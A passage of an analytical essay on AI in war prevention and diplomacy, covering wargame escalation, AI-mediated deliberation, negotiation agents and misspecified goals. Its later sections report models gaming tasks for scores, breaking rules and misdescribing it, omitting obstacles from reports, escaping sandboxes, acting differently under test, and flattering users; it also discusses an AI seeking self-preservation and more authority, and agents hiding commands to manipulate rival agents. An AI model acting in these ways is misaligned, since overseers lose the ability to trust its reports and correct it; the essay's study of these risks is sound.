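The participants were students rather than cabinet ministers, and the second round included only 45 decisions. Nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so we cannot say whether 33 per cent is low. Even a low figure would not prove that the models chose badly, because people can agree on a bad decision, as the governments of 1914 would have done about mobilising.

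### Films, textbooks and a missing war

As AI Frontiers points out, there are no data on how to fight a nuclear war. Language models are instead trained on strategists' writing, novels and film scripts, nearly all of which are about crises that get worse. In the 2024 experiment, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be a helpful assistant justified one of its diplomatic moves with the opening text of *Star Wars*.

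Rivera and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to escalate may come as much from textbooks as from films. Scholars of international relations mostly study how countries escalate, so a model trained on their work will have seen more about how wars start than about how to avoid or end them. Payne adds that Cold War writers often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, which might explain why his models seemed to treat all-out war, rather than the first nuclear strike, as off limits. He also considers whether models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

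These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not separate them. Researchers could test the effect of fiction simply by describing one crisis twice with identical facts, once in the style of a thriller and once in the style of a diplomatic cable. If the thriller version led to more nuclear strikes, fiction would be influencing the model, and A's cabinet could reduce that influence by writing plain briefings. To test the effect of textbooks, researchers would have to train a model on a different selection of books, or add many accounts of crises that ended peacefully.

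*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* mentions WarAgent, a project in which language models acted out the two world wars. Lookahead bias affects such replays too, because the models' training data included accounts of how both wars went.

### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne had the models play characters. The briefing described one state's leader as "unpredictable", "dramatic" and inclined to take risks. When Gemini wrote in that role that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that the briefings cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently with the same ones. That is a good argument that models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave without a character to play.

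An adviser's job is different in ways that ought to matter. An adviser can ask questions, propose options that are not on a list and say that it does not know. The goal is also different, since Payne's models were trying to win a contest, whereas A's cabinet asked for a plan to keep the country out of a war. The CSIS questions are closer to advice because they require a recommendation, but the model cannot ask questions or attach conditions to its answer.

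AI Frontiers argues that this whole line of research is misdirected because no leader would hand over a nuclear decision or follow a machine against their own judgement. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control. Jensen and colleagues accept this but argue that a model can still influence which assessments and options reach the leader. If an AI drafts the list of options and includes a nuclear threat one time in five, the threat starts to look like a normal option.

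Findings from role-playing are more relevant to scenario planning, in which a language model plays country B's leader hundreds of times. If the simulated leader almost never makes a concession, too many runs will end in war, and country A's cabinet may decide that talking is pointless. Developers could check for this by having the model play crises that both sides ended with concessions, such as the Cuban missile crisis, with the names and details changed so that the model doesn't recognise them.

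To learn how AI models would advise governments in a crisis, researchers still need to test the same model on the same crisis in three roles: a leader playing to win, a leader trying to avoid war, and an adviser who can write its own proposals. They would run each version many times, with and without a deadline, and have experienced diplomats respond to the same briefings. If the model threatened nuclear war only when playing to win, the design of the games would explain most of the alarming results. If it did so as an adviser instructed to keep the peace, A's cabinet would have good reason not to use it in the crisis.

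## Has AI helped people reach agreements, and do leaders act on its advice?

An envoy between A and B would need a text that people who disagree can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom to test an AI that drafts such texts. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

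### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five people from villages on both sides of the border discuss whether all soldiers should leave the area. One round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model turns the five opinions into many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election with those predictions.
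4. The five people rank the leading statements themselves, and the winner goes back to all of them.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the group ranks those too, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The election needs a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose five of nine people want the soldiers to leave and four want them to stay. If the AI writes two almost identical statements for leaving and only first choices count, the five may split three to two, and the statement for staying would win with four votes. The Habermas Machine uses full rankings and a rule that prevents this, so a statement for leaving would win. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other part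 of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. An organiser could also change the rule to give a minority more weight, so A and B would have to agree on the rule before they trusted the result.

### What the experiments found

To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. But the mediators were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the opinions did not differ significantly.

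The process also changed some people's minds. The team measured agreement in each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a three-to-two split scored 20 and a four-to-one split scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides typically moves a group's score by 40 points, so this is roughly one net change of side for every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

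People who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, moved no closer together. But groups did converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who writes the text. The AI has a clearer advantage in speed, writing statements in seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The Brexit result is probably more relevant to a mediator, because people at war have usually taken sides long ago.

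The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and its participants risked nothing by agreeing. Villagers from A and B could endorse a statement about withdrawal without any soldiers withdrawing, and the statement would not solve the commitment problem between their governments.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions whether the participants found common ground, arguing that rankings cannot show whether people took in each other's reasons or the AI merely found wording acceptable to everyone. Diplomats sometimes want such wording because it lets both sides sign, but the disagreement may return later. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments still dispute whether this meant all of those territories. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection by the philosopher Volpe,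 who argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion to aim at consensus.

Other follow-up work deals with getting people to take part. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), some groups are much less willing to join a discussion if an AI mediates it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a fast mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back, and it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save time, but a representative could misjudge a participant's views, and the participant might never see the statement it had accepted. The original system, by contrast, asks people to vote on the result.

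### Dialogues in real conflicts

The United Nations has used a simpler method in real conflicts since 2020. Participants in an online session type answers to a question and vote on some of each other's answers. Software from the company Remesh then estimates how they would have voted on the rest. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN has run more than 60 of these dialogues. Konya works for Remesh. The Finnish peace organisation CMI (2026) reports that up to 1,000 people can take part at once in their own languages and dialects.

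The best-known dialogues took place in Libya. On 16 October 2020 UNSMIL, the UN's mission there, held a two-hour session with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. Most of them agreed that the conflict had no military solution. A week later the warring sides signed a ceasefire, but their officers had negotiated it in separate talks. A second session followed in January 2021. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76 per cent of participants favoured national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69 per cent wanted a unified interim government before then. Libyan delegates at UN talks had already set the election date.

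Libya got a unified interim government in March 2021, but the planned elections never took place. UNSMIL's *SRSG Tetteh* describes an online discussion, held years later, with about 100 Libyans on a viable path toward elections. UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* reports nearly 6,000 responses to a more recent survey. Libya's rival leaders already knew in 2021 that the public wanted to vote, but they had not agreed on who could stand and under what law.

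The figures from Libya also have weaknesses. Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo* (2021) pointed out that the UN's summary contained no criticism of the UN, although Libyans often criticised it fiercely on social media. A news report carried by Chitral News said only about half of those who signed on kept writing answers until the end. UN Web TV's *Making People's Voices Matter* presents the dialogues as a way to make peace processes more inclusive. They reached people who would never have had a seat at the talks, but nobody has measured whether the dialogues changed what the negotiators did.

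CMI tried a different method in Yemen in early 2025, which Kufus (2026), an adviser to CMI, describes in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*. A WhatsApp chatbot asked 150 young people ten open questions about a plan for the country's future that the main parties had drawn up. About 60 per cent of the answers were voice messages. AI transcribed and translated them, then sorted them into themes. Seventy-seven per cent of participants viewed the plan favourably, which is unsurprising because party officials had nominated them.

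The disagreements are more informative. Participants split almost evenly on whether reconciliation was possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helped, and whether democracy or stability should come first, and a mediator could use that list. However, the AI sometimes confused "federalism" with "decentralisation", a distinction over which a peace agreement in Yemen could fail, and staff had to correct the errors.

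The consultation was small enough for one person to read in full. If 150 people each give ten answers of 250 words, they produce about 375,000 words, which a fast reader could finish in three or four working days. The AI therefore probably helped mainly with transcription and translation. The chatbot mainly made it safer to take part, because people did not have to travel through checkpoints.

Konya and colleagues describe the hardest of these cases. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, first in separate groups and then together. The researchers ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. Suppose 95 per cent of participants from village A and 40 per cent from village B support a statement, and A has three times as many participants. Overall support is 81 per cent, but the statement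 scores only 40 per cent under this rule. A language model condensed the best-supported statements, reviewers from both sides checked the wording, and the participants voted on the final texts without AI.

At least 90 per cent of each group backed five demands to world leaders. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. The statement with the least support, at 84 per cent, was more specific than most and demanded an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion. Konya and colleagues warn that their method may favour bland statements, because specific ones can lose support. The participants had chosen to work for peace, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

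The AI cut the drafting, which can take months, to a few hours. A small group of Israelis and Palestinians, rather than the AI, drew the most useful distinction when they reviewed the results of the first dialogue. The Israeli Jews in that dialogue had ruled out any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. Reviewers worried that this might also rule out explaining why the attack happened, and the group agreed to separate the two. Israel and Hamas did not agree to a ceasefire until January 2025, six months after the peacebuilders had asked for one, and it collapsed in March.

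### Tools for professional negotiators

Researchers and companies are also building AI for the people who conduct the talks, but with fewer results so far. Harvard's Belfer Center has one such project, originally named MOVE 37 and now called Computational Statecraft. Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* lists the project's aims but no measured results. The team gave a demonstration in April 2026, according to Belfer Center (2026).

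Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel at which the team described the tools it plans, including research agents, live transcription and displays that track each country's position. One panellist, Gabriela Ramos, had helped negotiate a UNESCO agreement on AI ethics among 193 countries, a process that produced 55,000 comments. AI is good at sorting comments. Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, named three harder problems: representing a negotiation that changes as people react to one another, dealing with parties who lie, and defining success when many parties want different things. Nobody can measure whether such a tool works without solving the last problem.

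The peace strategist at Transcend, a company that analyses conflicts, told WTOP that AI can cut the time an analysis takes from months to moments. The company reported no test of whether the faster analysis is as good. Its founder thinks trust and political will should be left to people.

Professional mediators seem interested but cautious. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists. Participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and AI misrepresenting what a party had said. The report recommends tests designed for mediation and a small trial of a simulation tool. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) has a similarly limited aim. Its AI interviews each party before the talks and writes a summary for a human mediator to check.

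### AI agents that bargain

Experiments in which AI negotiates for itself have produced more quantitative evidence. In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Over 40 games, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. But Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games and found that Cicero won through strategy but was poor at persuasion.

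Other experiments show that AI negotiators can easily be tricked. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that an AI could improve its results against GPT-4 by 20 per cent if it pretended to be desperate. Program on Negotiation's *AI Summit* (2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament for computer strategies. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which held well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones gained more from the deals they made. Some entrants had their agents hide commands in their messages to manipulate the other side's agent. If A's delegate followed such a command, B could learn how many brigades A was really prepared to withdraw.

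AI may be more useful when it helps people talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI suggested more considerate wording to one of two people arguing online about politics. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. Better conversations may be enough to keep talks going, but they would not settle a dispute over territory.

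### Rwanda and the gap between warning and response

Most of these tools produce information or drafts, so they can prevent a war only if leaders act on them. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN's peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York that an informant inside a militia had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was to kill them. The informant said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's hidden weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters told him that a raid would exceed his mandate and instructed him to inform Rwanda's president and three embassies.

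The genocide began on 7 April and killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days. Ten Belgian peacekeepers died on the first day, and Belgium withdrew its troops. On 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. In May it approved 5,500 troops, but by late July only about 550 were in the country. By May, a lack of information could not explain the failure to act. An independent inquiry for the UN concluded in 1999 that the organisation had lacked resources and the will to act. American leaders had been especially reluctant because 18 of their soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia six months before the genocide.

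The political scientist Alan Kuperman puts more weight on the lack of information. He argued in 2000 that Western leaders could not have been sure that the genocide in Rwanda was nationwide until about 20 April, when many of the victims were already dead. An American intervention launched then, he estimated, would have saved at most about 125,000 people. If he is right, better and faster analysis could have mattered a great deal, provided that someone had troops ready to send.

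In a 1997 study of the gap between warning and response, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that earlier warnings do not help much if officials see the stakes as low or the response as burdensome. Officials may also resist a warning because accepting it would force an unpleasant decision. In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto cautioned that warnings look clearer in hindsight, and that officials listen more to some sources than to others. AI could help here by comparing a new report with hundreds of earlier ones, but it would first have to earn officials' trust.

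A simple calculation separates what a better forecast can change from what it cannot. Suppose a government acts when

p × s × V > c

where p is the chance of a massacre, s is the share of the harm that acting would prevent, V is how much the government values preventing it, and c is the political cost of acting. With s = 0.4, V = 50 and c = 10, the government acts once p is above 50 per cent, and an AI that raises its estimate from 20 to 70 per cent changes the decision. If V is only 15, the left side cannot exceed 6, so the government does nothing even if it is certain. But if someone finds an equally effective option that costs 3, the same indifferent government will act once p passes 50 per cent.

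### Is political will the bottleneck?

Sceptics think most wars resemble the case in which V is too low or c is too high. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. An AI system could identify what should happen and have no way to bring it about. They also argue that a technology changes society only as fast as organisations can adapt to it. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and mistakes in nuclear diplomacy are among the most dangerous.

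Institutions can also ignore good advice because it doesn't fit their habits. Brewer (2026) argues in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* that American officials have assumed since the Cold War that overwhelming military and economic power will produce the political results they want, and that they do not take negotiation seriously enough. If officials expected to win without a settlement, an AI that found a promising one would have little effect on them.

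CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used AI to explore possible settlements of the war in Ukraine, and notes that peace talks tend to last longer than people expect. The research it draws on attributes this to many political factors besides the fighting. AI can draft many settlements quickly, but each government still needs time to persuade its army, allies and voters to accept one.

Historical evidence suggests that political will depends partly on the options available. In the late 1970s, governments negotiating the Law of the Sea treaty could not agree on how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. A team at MIT had built a computer model of the costs and profits. Delegates distrusted it at first because it was American, but its results contradicted claims on both sides, and it became a common basis for the talks. James Sebenius, an American delegate, credited it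 with helping them reach agreement on payments. Even so, in 1982 a new American president, Ronald Reagan, refused to sign the treaty because of its rules on seabed mining.

Easier verification has also made leaders more willing to take risks. In 1975 Israel agreed to give up two strategic mountain passes in Egypt's Sinai desert. As part of the deal, American civilians ran watch stations and electronic sensors there, so both sides would learn quickly of any advance. The sensors worked because Egypt and Israel already wanted an agreement and trusted the Americans to run them. An AI that watched B's launchers reliably could do the same for A, but only if B wanted a deal too.

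Macedonia is an example of leaders acting on a warning. In December 1992, with war under way elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia, the Security Council sent peacekeepers there before any fighting had started. The force had only about 1,000 troops, so it was politically easy to send. Macedonia stayed at peace while they were there, though nobody can prove that they were the reason. In 1999, after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, China put that dispute ahead of the warning and vetoed an extension of the mission. An armed conflict broke out two years later.

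Forecasts shared among governments could help when allies disagree about a danger. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials warned that it was coming. Many French and German officials doubted them, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons. A forecaster whose record all four governments had followed for years might have convinced the French and Germans sooner and given them more time to prepare. It would have been much less likely to change Vladimir Putin's mind.

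These cases support a limited version of the reply. Analysis helped when the parties already wanted a deal but lacked a trusted fact or an easy way to check compliance, and it did not help when a government preferred no deal. A planner should therefore work as hard to make action easy as to make its warnings accurate.

### Governments that have consulted AI

Politicians already ask chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, and drew criticism for it. Records released to *New Scientist* that year showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026.

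Diplomats and spies use AI for more specialised work. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* mentions using it to draft speeches, analyse videos of Security Council debates and detect early signs of conflict. *The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built chatbots that imitate foreign leaders so that analysts could question them. A's cabinet might want a similar chatbot of B's leader, though with the same doubts about whether it had his private information.

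People can use AI often without using it well. At the MOVE 37 panel, Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, presented a survey of 5,000 of them. More than 90 per cent saw great potential for AI in government, but only 26 per cent said they understood their own country's ethical rules for it. She added that governments rarely evaluate their AI trials, and that people stop checking an AI once it is usually right.

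There is no publicly documented case of a government changing a decision about war or peace because of an AI's advice. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, since cabinet papers often stay secret for decades and leaders have little reason to credit a machine. A's cabinet could create better evidence with very little effort. Each minister would write down a preferred course of action before reading the AI's plan and again afterwards, and an archive would keep both answers. After a few dozen crises, historians could see how often the advice changed a minister's mind and whether those changes made things better.

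## What if the AI misreads the goal or pursues another?

After the crisis, A's cabinet might give its AI a standing instruction to minimise the chance of war. It sounds harmless, but it is a misspecified goal, meaning that an AI can satisfy it in ways its author did not want. At least four kinds of plan would satisfy it very well:

- Surrender. A gives B the valley and whatever B demands next. B has no reason to fight for things it can have by asking.
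- Domination. A becomes so strong that no other government dares to resist it, and then dictates terms to them all.
- Universal surveillance. The AI reads every message and tracks every person on both sides of the border, so the police can arrest anyone who starts planning an attack.
- Permanent rule by the present powers. Shifts in military strength can cause preventive wars, and new leaders are hard to predict. The AI therefore helps today's rulers to stay in office and stops weaker states from growing stronger.

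The measure of success can also mislead the AI. The Uppsala programme counts deaths in fighting between organised groups, and separately counts unarmed civilians killed in massacres. If the cabinet judged the AI by battle deaths, the killings of a dictator who disarmed his opponents first would not count against it. The instruction also doesn't specify a time period. Giving up the valley might lower the risk of war this month but raise it over ten years, because B would learn that threats work.

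### Closing the gaps one at a time

The cabinet could rule out the bad plans by adding constraints, but each one leaves something open.

| Constraint added | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its territory and independence | Surrender | A dominates B |
| A does not attack or threaten other states | Domination by force | Domination through debt or trade, and surveillance |
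| The plan respects the two UN human rights covenants | Mass arrests and indiscriminate surveillance | Surveillance that a friendly court approves, and rulers who never leave |
| Voters can remove the government and reverse the plan | Permanent rule in A | The AI talks voters into keeping the government, and B's dictator stays |
| The AI does not lie | Consent won by false claims | A selection of true facts that points to one answer |

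The human rights constraint allows more than it seems to. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and a government that writes the laws and appoints the judges has considerable influence over what counts as arbitrary.

The constraints also make war more likely than under the plans they exclude. Suppose surrender would leave a 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, and the best plan that meets all five constraints would leave a 3 per cent chance. A cabinet that chooses the constrained plan accepts thirty times the risk to keep the country's independence, rights and elections. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but it means the cabinet never wanted to minimise the chance of war.

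An AI can also follow the wording of a constraint and still defeat its purpose. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) imagines a future in which the rules forbid any AGI to harm a human being. An American and a Chinese AGI fight each other without directly harming anyone, but they destroy nearly all advanced technology and set humanity back to the seventeenth century. The story illustrates how much a simple rule can leave out, though it is not evidence about what AGI would do.

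"Protect democracy" has similar problems. An AI could satisfy it by cancelling any election that an anti-democratic party might win. Algeria's army did this in January 1992, after an Islamist party won the first round of a parliamentary election, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. If the cabinet forbids cancelling elections, the AI could instead ban the party or censor what voters read. If the cabinet forbids those too, voters could elect a party that abolishes elections. Germany's constitution addresses that danger by letting its highest court ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order, and the court has banned two. Such bans also limit voters' choice, so supporters of democracy disagree about whether they protect it.

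Today's language models can interpret ordinary speech, so they are less likely to make crude mistakes such as proposing surrender to a cabinet that wants to avoid war. But a model can interpret a goal correctly and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models bypass a task's rules to get a higher score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can apparently reduce the problem a great deal, at least where a tester can tell whether the model did the task, but nobody can tell for years whether a plan to prevent war has worked.

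### When peace, democracy and rights conflict

Even an AI that understood its instructions perfectly would face conflicts among the three goals.

Peace can conflict with justice. In 2016 Colombia's government and the FARC rebels agreed to end a war that had lasted more than fifty years. People who confessed to grave crimes would face five to eight years of restricted liberty instead of long prison terms. Voters rejected the agreement by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. Many opponents thought the punishments were too light. The government renegotiated parts of it and had Congress approve the new version without a second referendum.

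Majority rule can conflict with minority rights. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters supported a ban on building new minarets, which restricted a small minority's freedom of religion.

Respecting a state's sovereignty can conflict with protecting the people inside it. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and an independent international commission later called it "illegal but legitimate".

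An AI cannot settle such conflicts by calculation alone. Suppose A could help end its fight with the militia by granting an amnesty to 60 men who murdered villagers. The AI estimates that 2,000 more people will die if talks fail, and that the amnesty would raise the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. By these estimates, the amnesty would save 400 lives on average. But the AI cannot calculate how many lives would justify letting 60 murderers go free, because no observation could show that its answer was wrong. It also cannot calculate whether the victims' families or the people still in danger should have more say.

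The cabinet would have no way to check the AI's answers to such questions. Some philosophers think the questions have correct answers, and a very capable AI might reason about them better than people do. But if people had to accept answers they could not check or reject, they would lose the democracy they had asked the AI to protect.

The best reply is that the AI can leave the question to people and show them the options and their drawbacks. It may also find an option that reduces the conflict, such as an amnesty only for men who testify about where the bodies are. This division of labour seems right, but it leaves the AI with a lot of influence. "Saves 400 lives" and "frees 60 murderers" describe the same amnesty, and ministers might choose differently depending on which description they read, so the cabinet should ask for both.

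### A planner with aims of its own

Choosing from the AI's options is safe only if the AI is trying to help. A misaligned AI might not be, even if nobody in A means any harm. Bengio points out that an autonomous AI can best achieve almost any long-term goal, including one that people gave it, by making sure it survives. An AI whose goal is to prevent wars cannot prevent them after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to make itself hard to replace.

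A misaligned planner could be very hard to notice. Suppose the cabinet thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would write convincing plans as often as an aligned one, a convincing plan should leave that estimate unchanged. Good short-term forecasts may not help either, because a misaligned AI trying to gain the cabinet's trust would also make them. The two AIs' plans would differ mainly in their results after ten or twenty years, and by then A might depend on the system.

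The cabinet should be more suspicious of a plan that gives the AI more authority. Suppose an honest AI would propose such a plan 10 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 60 per cent of the time. After seeing the proposal, the cabinet should raise its estimate of the chance that the AI is misaligned from 5 to 24 per cent. A mistake would also do more harm, because an AI with more authority is harder to correct. In Zweibelson's story, the American AGI insists that only its own control of all defence systems can stop a Chinese attack. It gets that control, and within 12 hours the Chinese AGI treats this as a threat and attacks.

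An honest AI might sometimes be right that it needs more authority, for example to enforce a treaty that neither side trusts the other to keep. The cabinet could also ask for the best plan that gives the AI no new powers and compare the two plans. If the risk of war is similar under both, A should choose the plan without new powers. If the AI claims the plan that gives it new powers makes war far less likely, people should check that claim before any other part of the plan.

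### Deception, unauthorised action and flattery in 2026

No frontier model is publicly known to have inserted its own aims into a government's plans, but models have misbehaved in smaller ways that would matter in a planner. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five broke the rules without being prompted to, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. When the institute asked the models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A's cabinet therefore could not rely on asking a delegate whether it had followed its instructions. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from both companies had also attacked "real people and organizations"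 during the institute's tests.

A planner can also mislead by leaving things out. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles they met out of reports on their work. OpenAI is investigating why. If a planner did this, A's cabinet might never learn that part of its strategy had failed.

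Two test results are encouraging, though both come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most of them escaping was the only way to solve the task. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models.

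Good results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is being tested. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one Anthropic audit, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a choice it made. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. This awareness may not make a model behave better in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier pair of models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

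Flattery is a milder kind of misalignment, and probably a more likely one when AI advises a cabinet. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which flattering AI made people more extreme and more certain in their views, yet people trusted it more and thought it less biased. *SWAY* (2026) cites research showing that this extra confidence does not necessarily bring people closer to the truth.

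*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that, in disputes between individuals, flattering AI made users more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Nobody has repeated the experiment with ministers. If flattery had the same effect on a general who blamed B for the explosion, the general would become more certain of B's guilt and less willing to telephone.

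### Can a cabinet argue with its planner?

A cabinet often relies on someone to argue against a bad plan, but an AI may win the argument even when the AI is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

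The AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters' results did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

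The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

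In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers recontacted participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

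The experts in this study competed with the AI to persuade online volunteers. The study did not test whether the AI could persuade the experts themselves, so the results do not show that an AI could talk a defence minister into a bad plan. The volunteers were also talking with strangers, and a minister may give more weight to a colleague of twenty years. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7).

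Even so, A's cabinet should take the results seriously. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. If ministers were as easy to persuade and four out of ten opposed a plan, the AI would win over about two of them and a human advocate about one. That could be enough to change the decision. The effect faded over ten months, but that would be too late to help a cabinet that had to decide by morning.

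The study also suggests a remedy. The cabinet could limit the AI to one page and a dozen claims, each with a source that an official checks before the meeting. Ministers would lose some useful information, but they cannot check 37 claims in 14 minutes anyway. They could also watch the AI debate a person instead of talking to it alone. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model won only 51.2 per cent of 100 debates against experienced debaters when outside raters judged them. The model's age may explain this result as well as the debate format does, so someone should repeat the test with a current model.

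### What each safeguard gives up

Every safeguard on the planner costs A something that it might need in a crisis.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What A gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Unauthorised action | Speed, and an enforcer that neither side can overrule | Ministers follow persuasive bad advice |
| Non-agentic AI, such as the proposed Scientist AI | Pursuit of hidden long-term aims | A delegate that can negotiate and adapt by itself | People build a bad plan from its forecasts |
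| Several independent systems | Reliance on one faulty system | Money, some secrecy and a single clear answer | The systems share a fault or cooperate |
| Reversible steps | Lasting damage | Promises that A cannot take back | Small steps add up to a large change |
| Human approval | Actions that nobody wanted | Speed | Tired officials approve everything |

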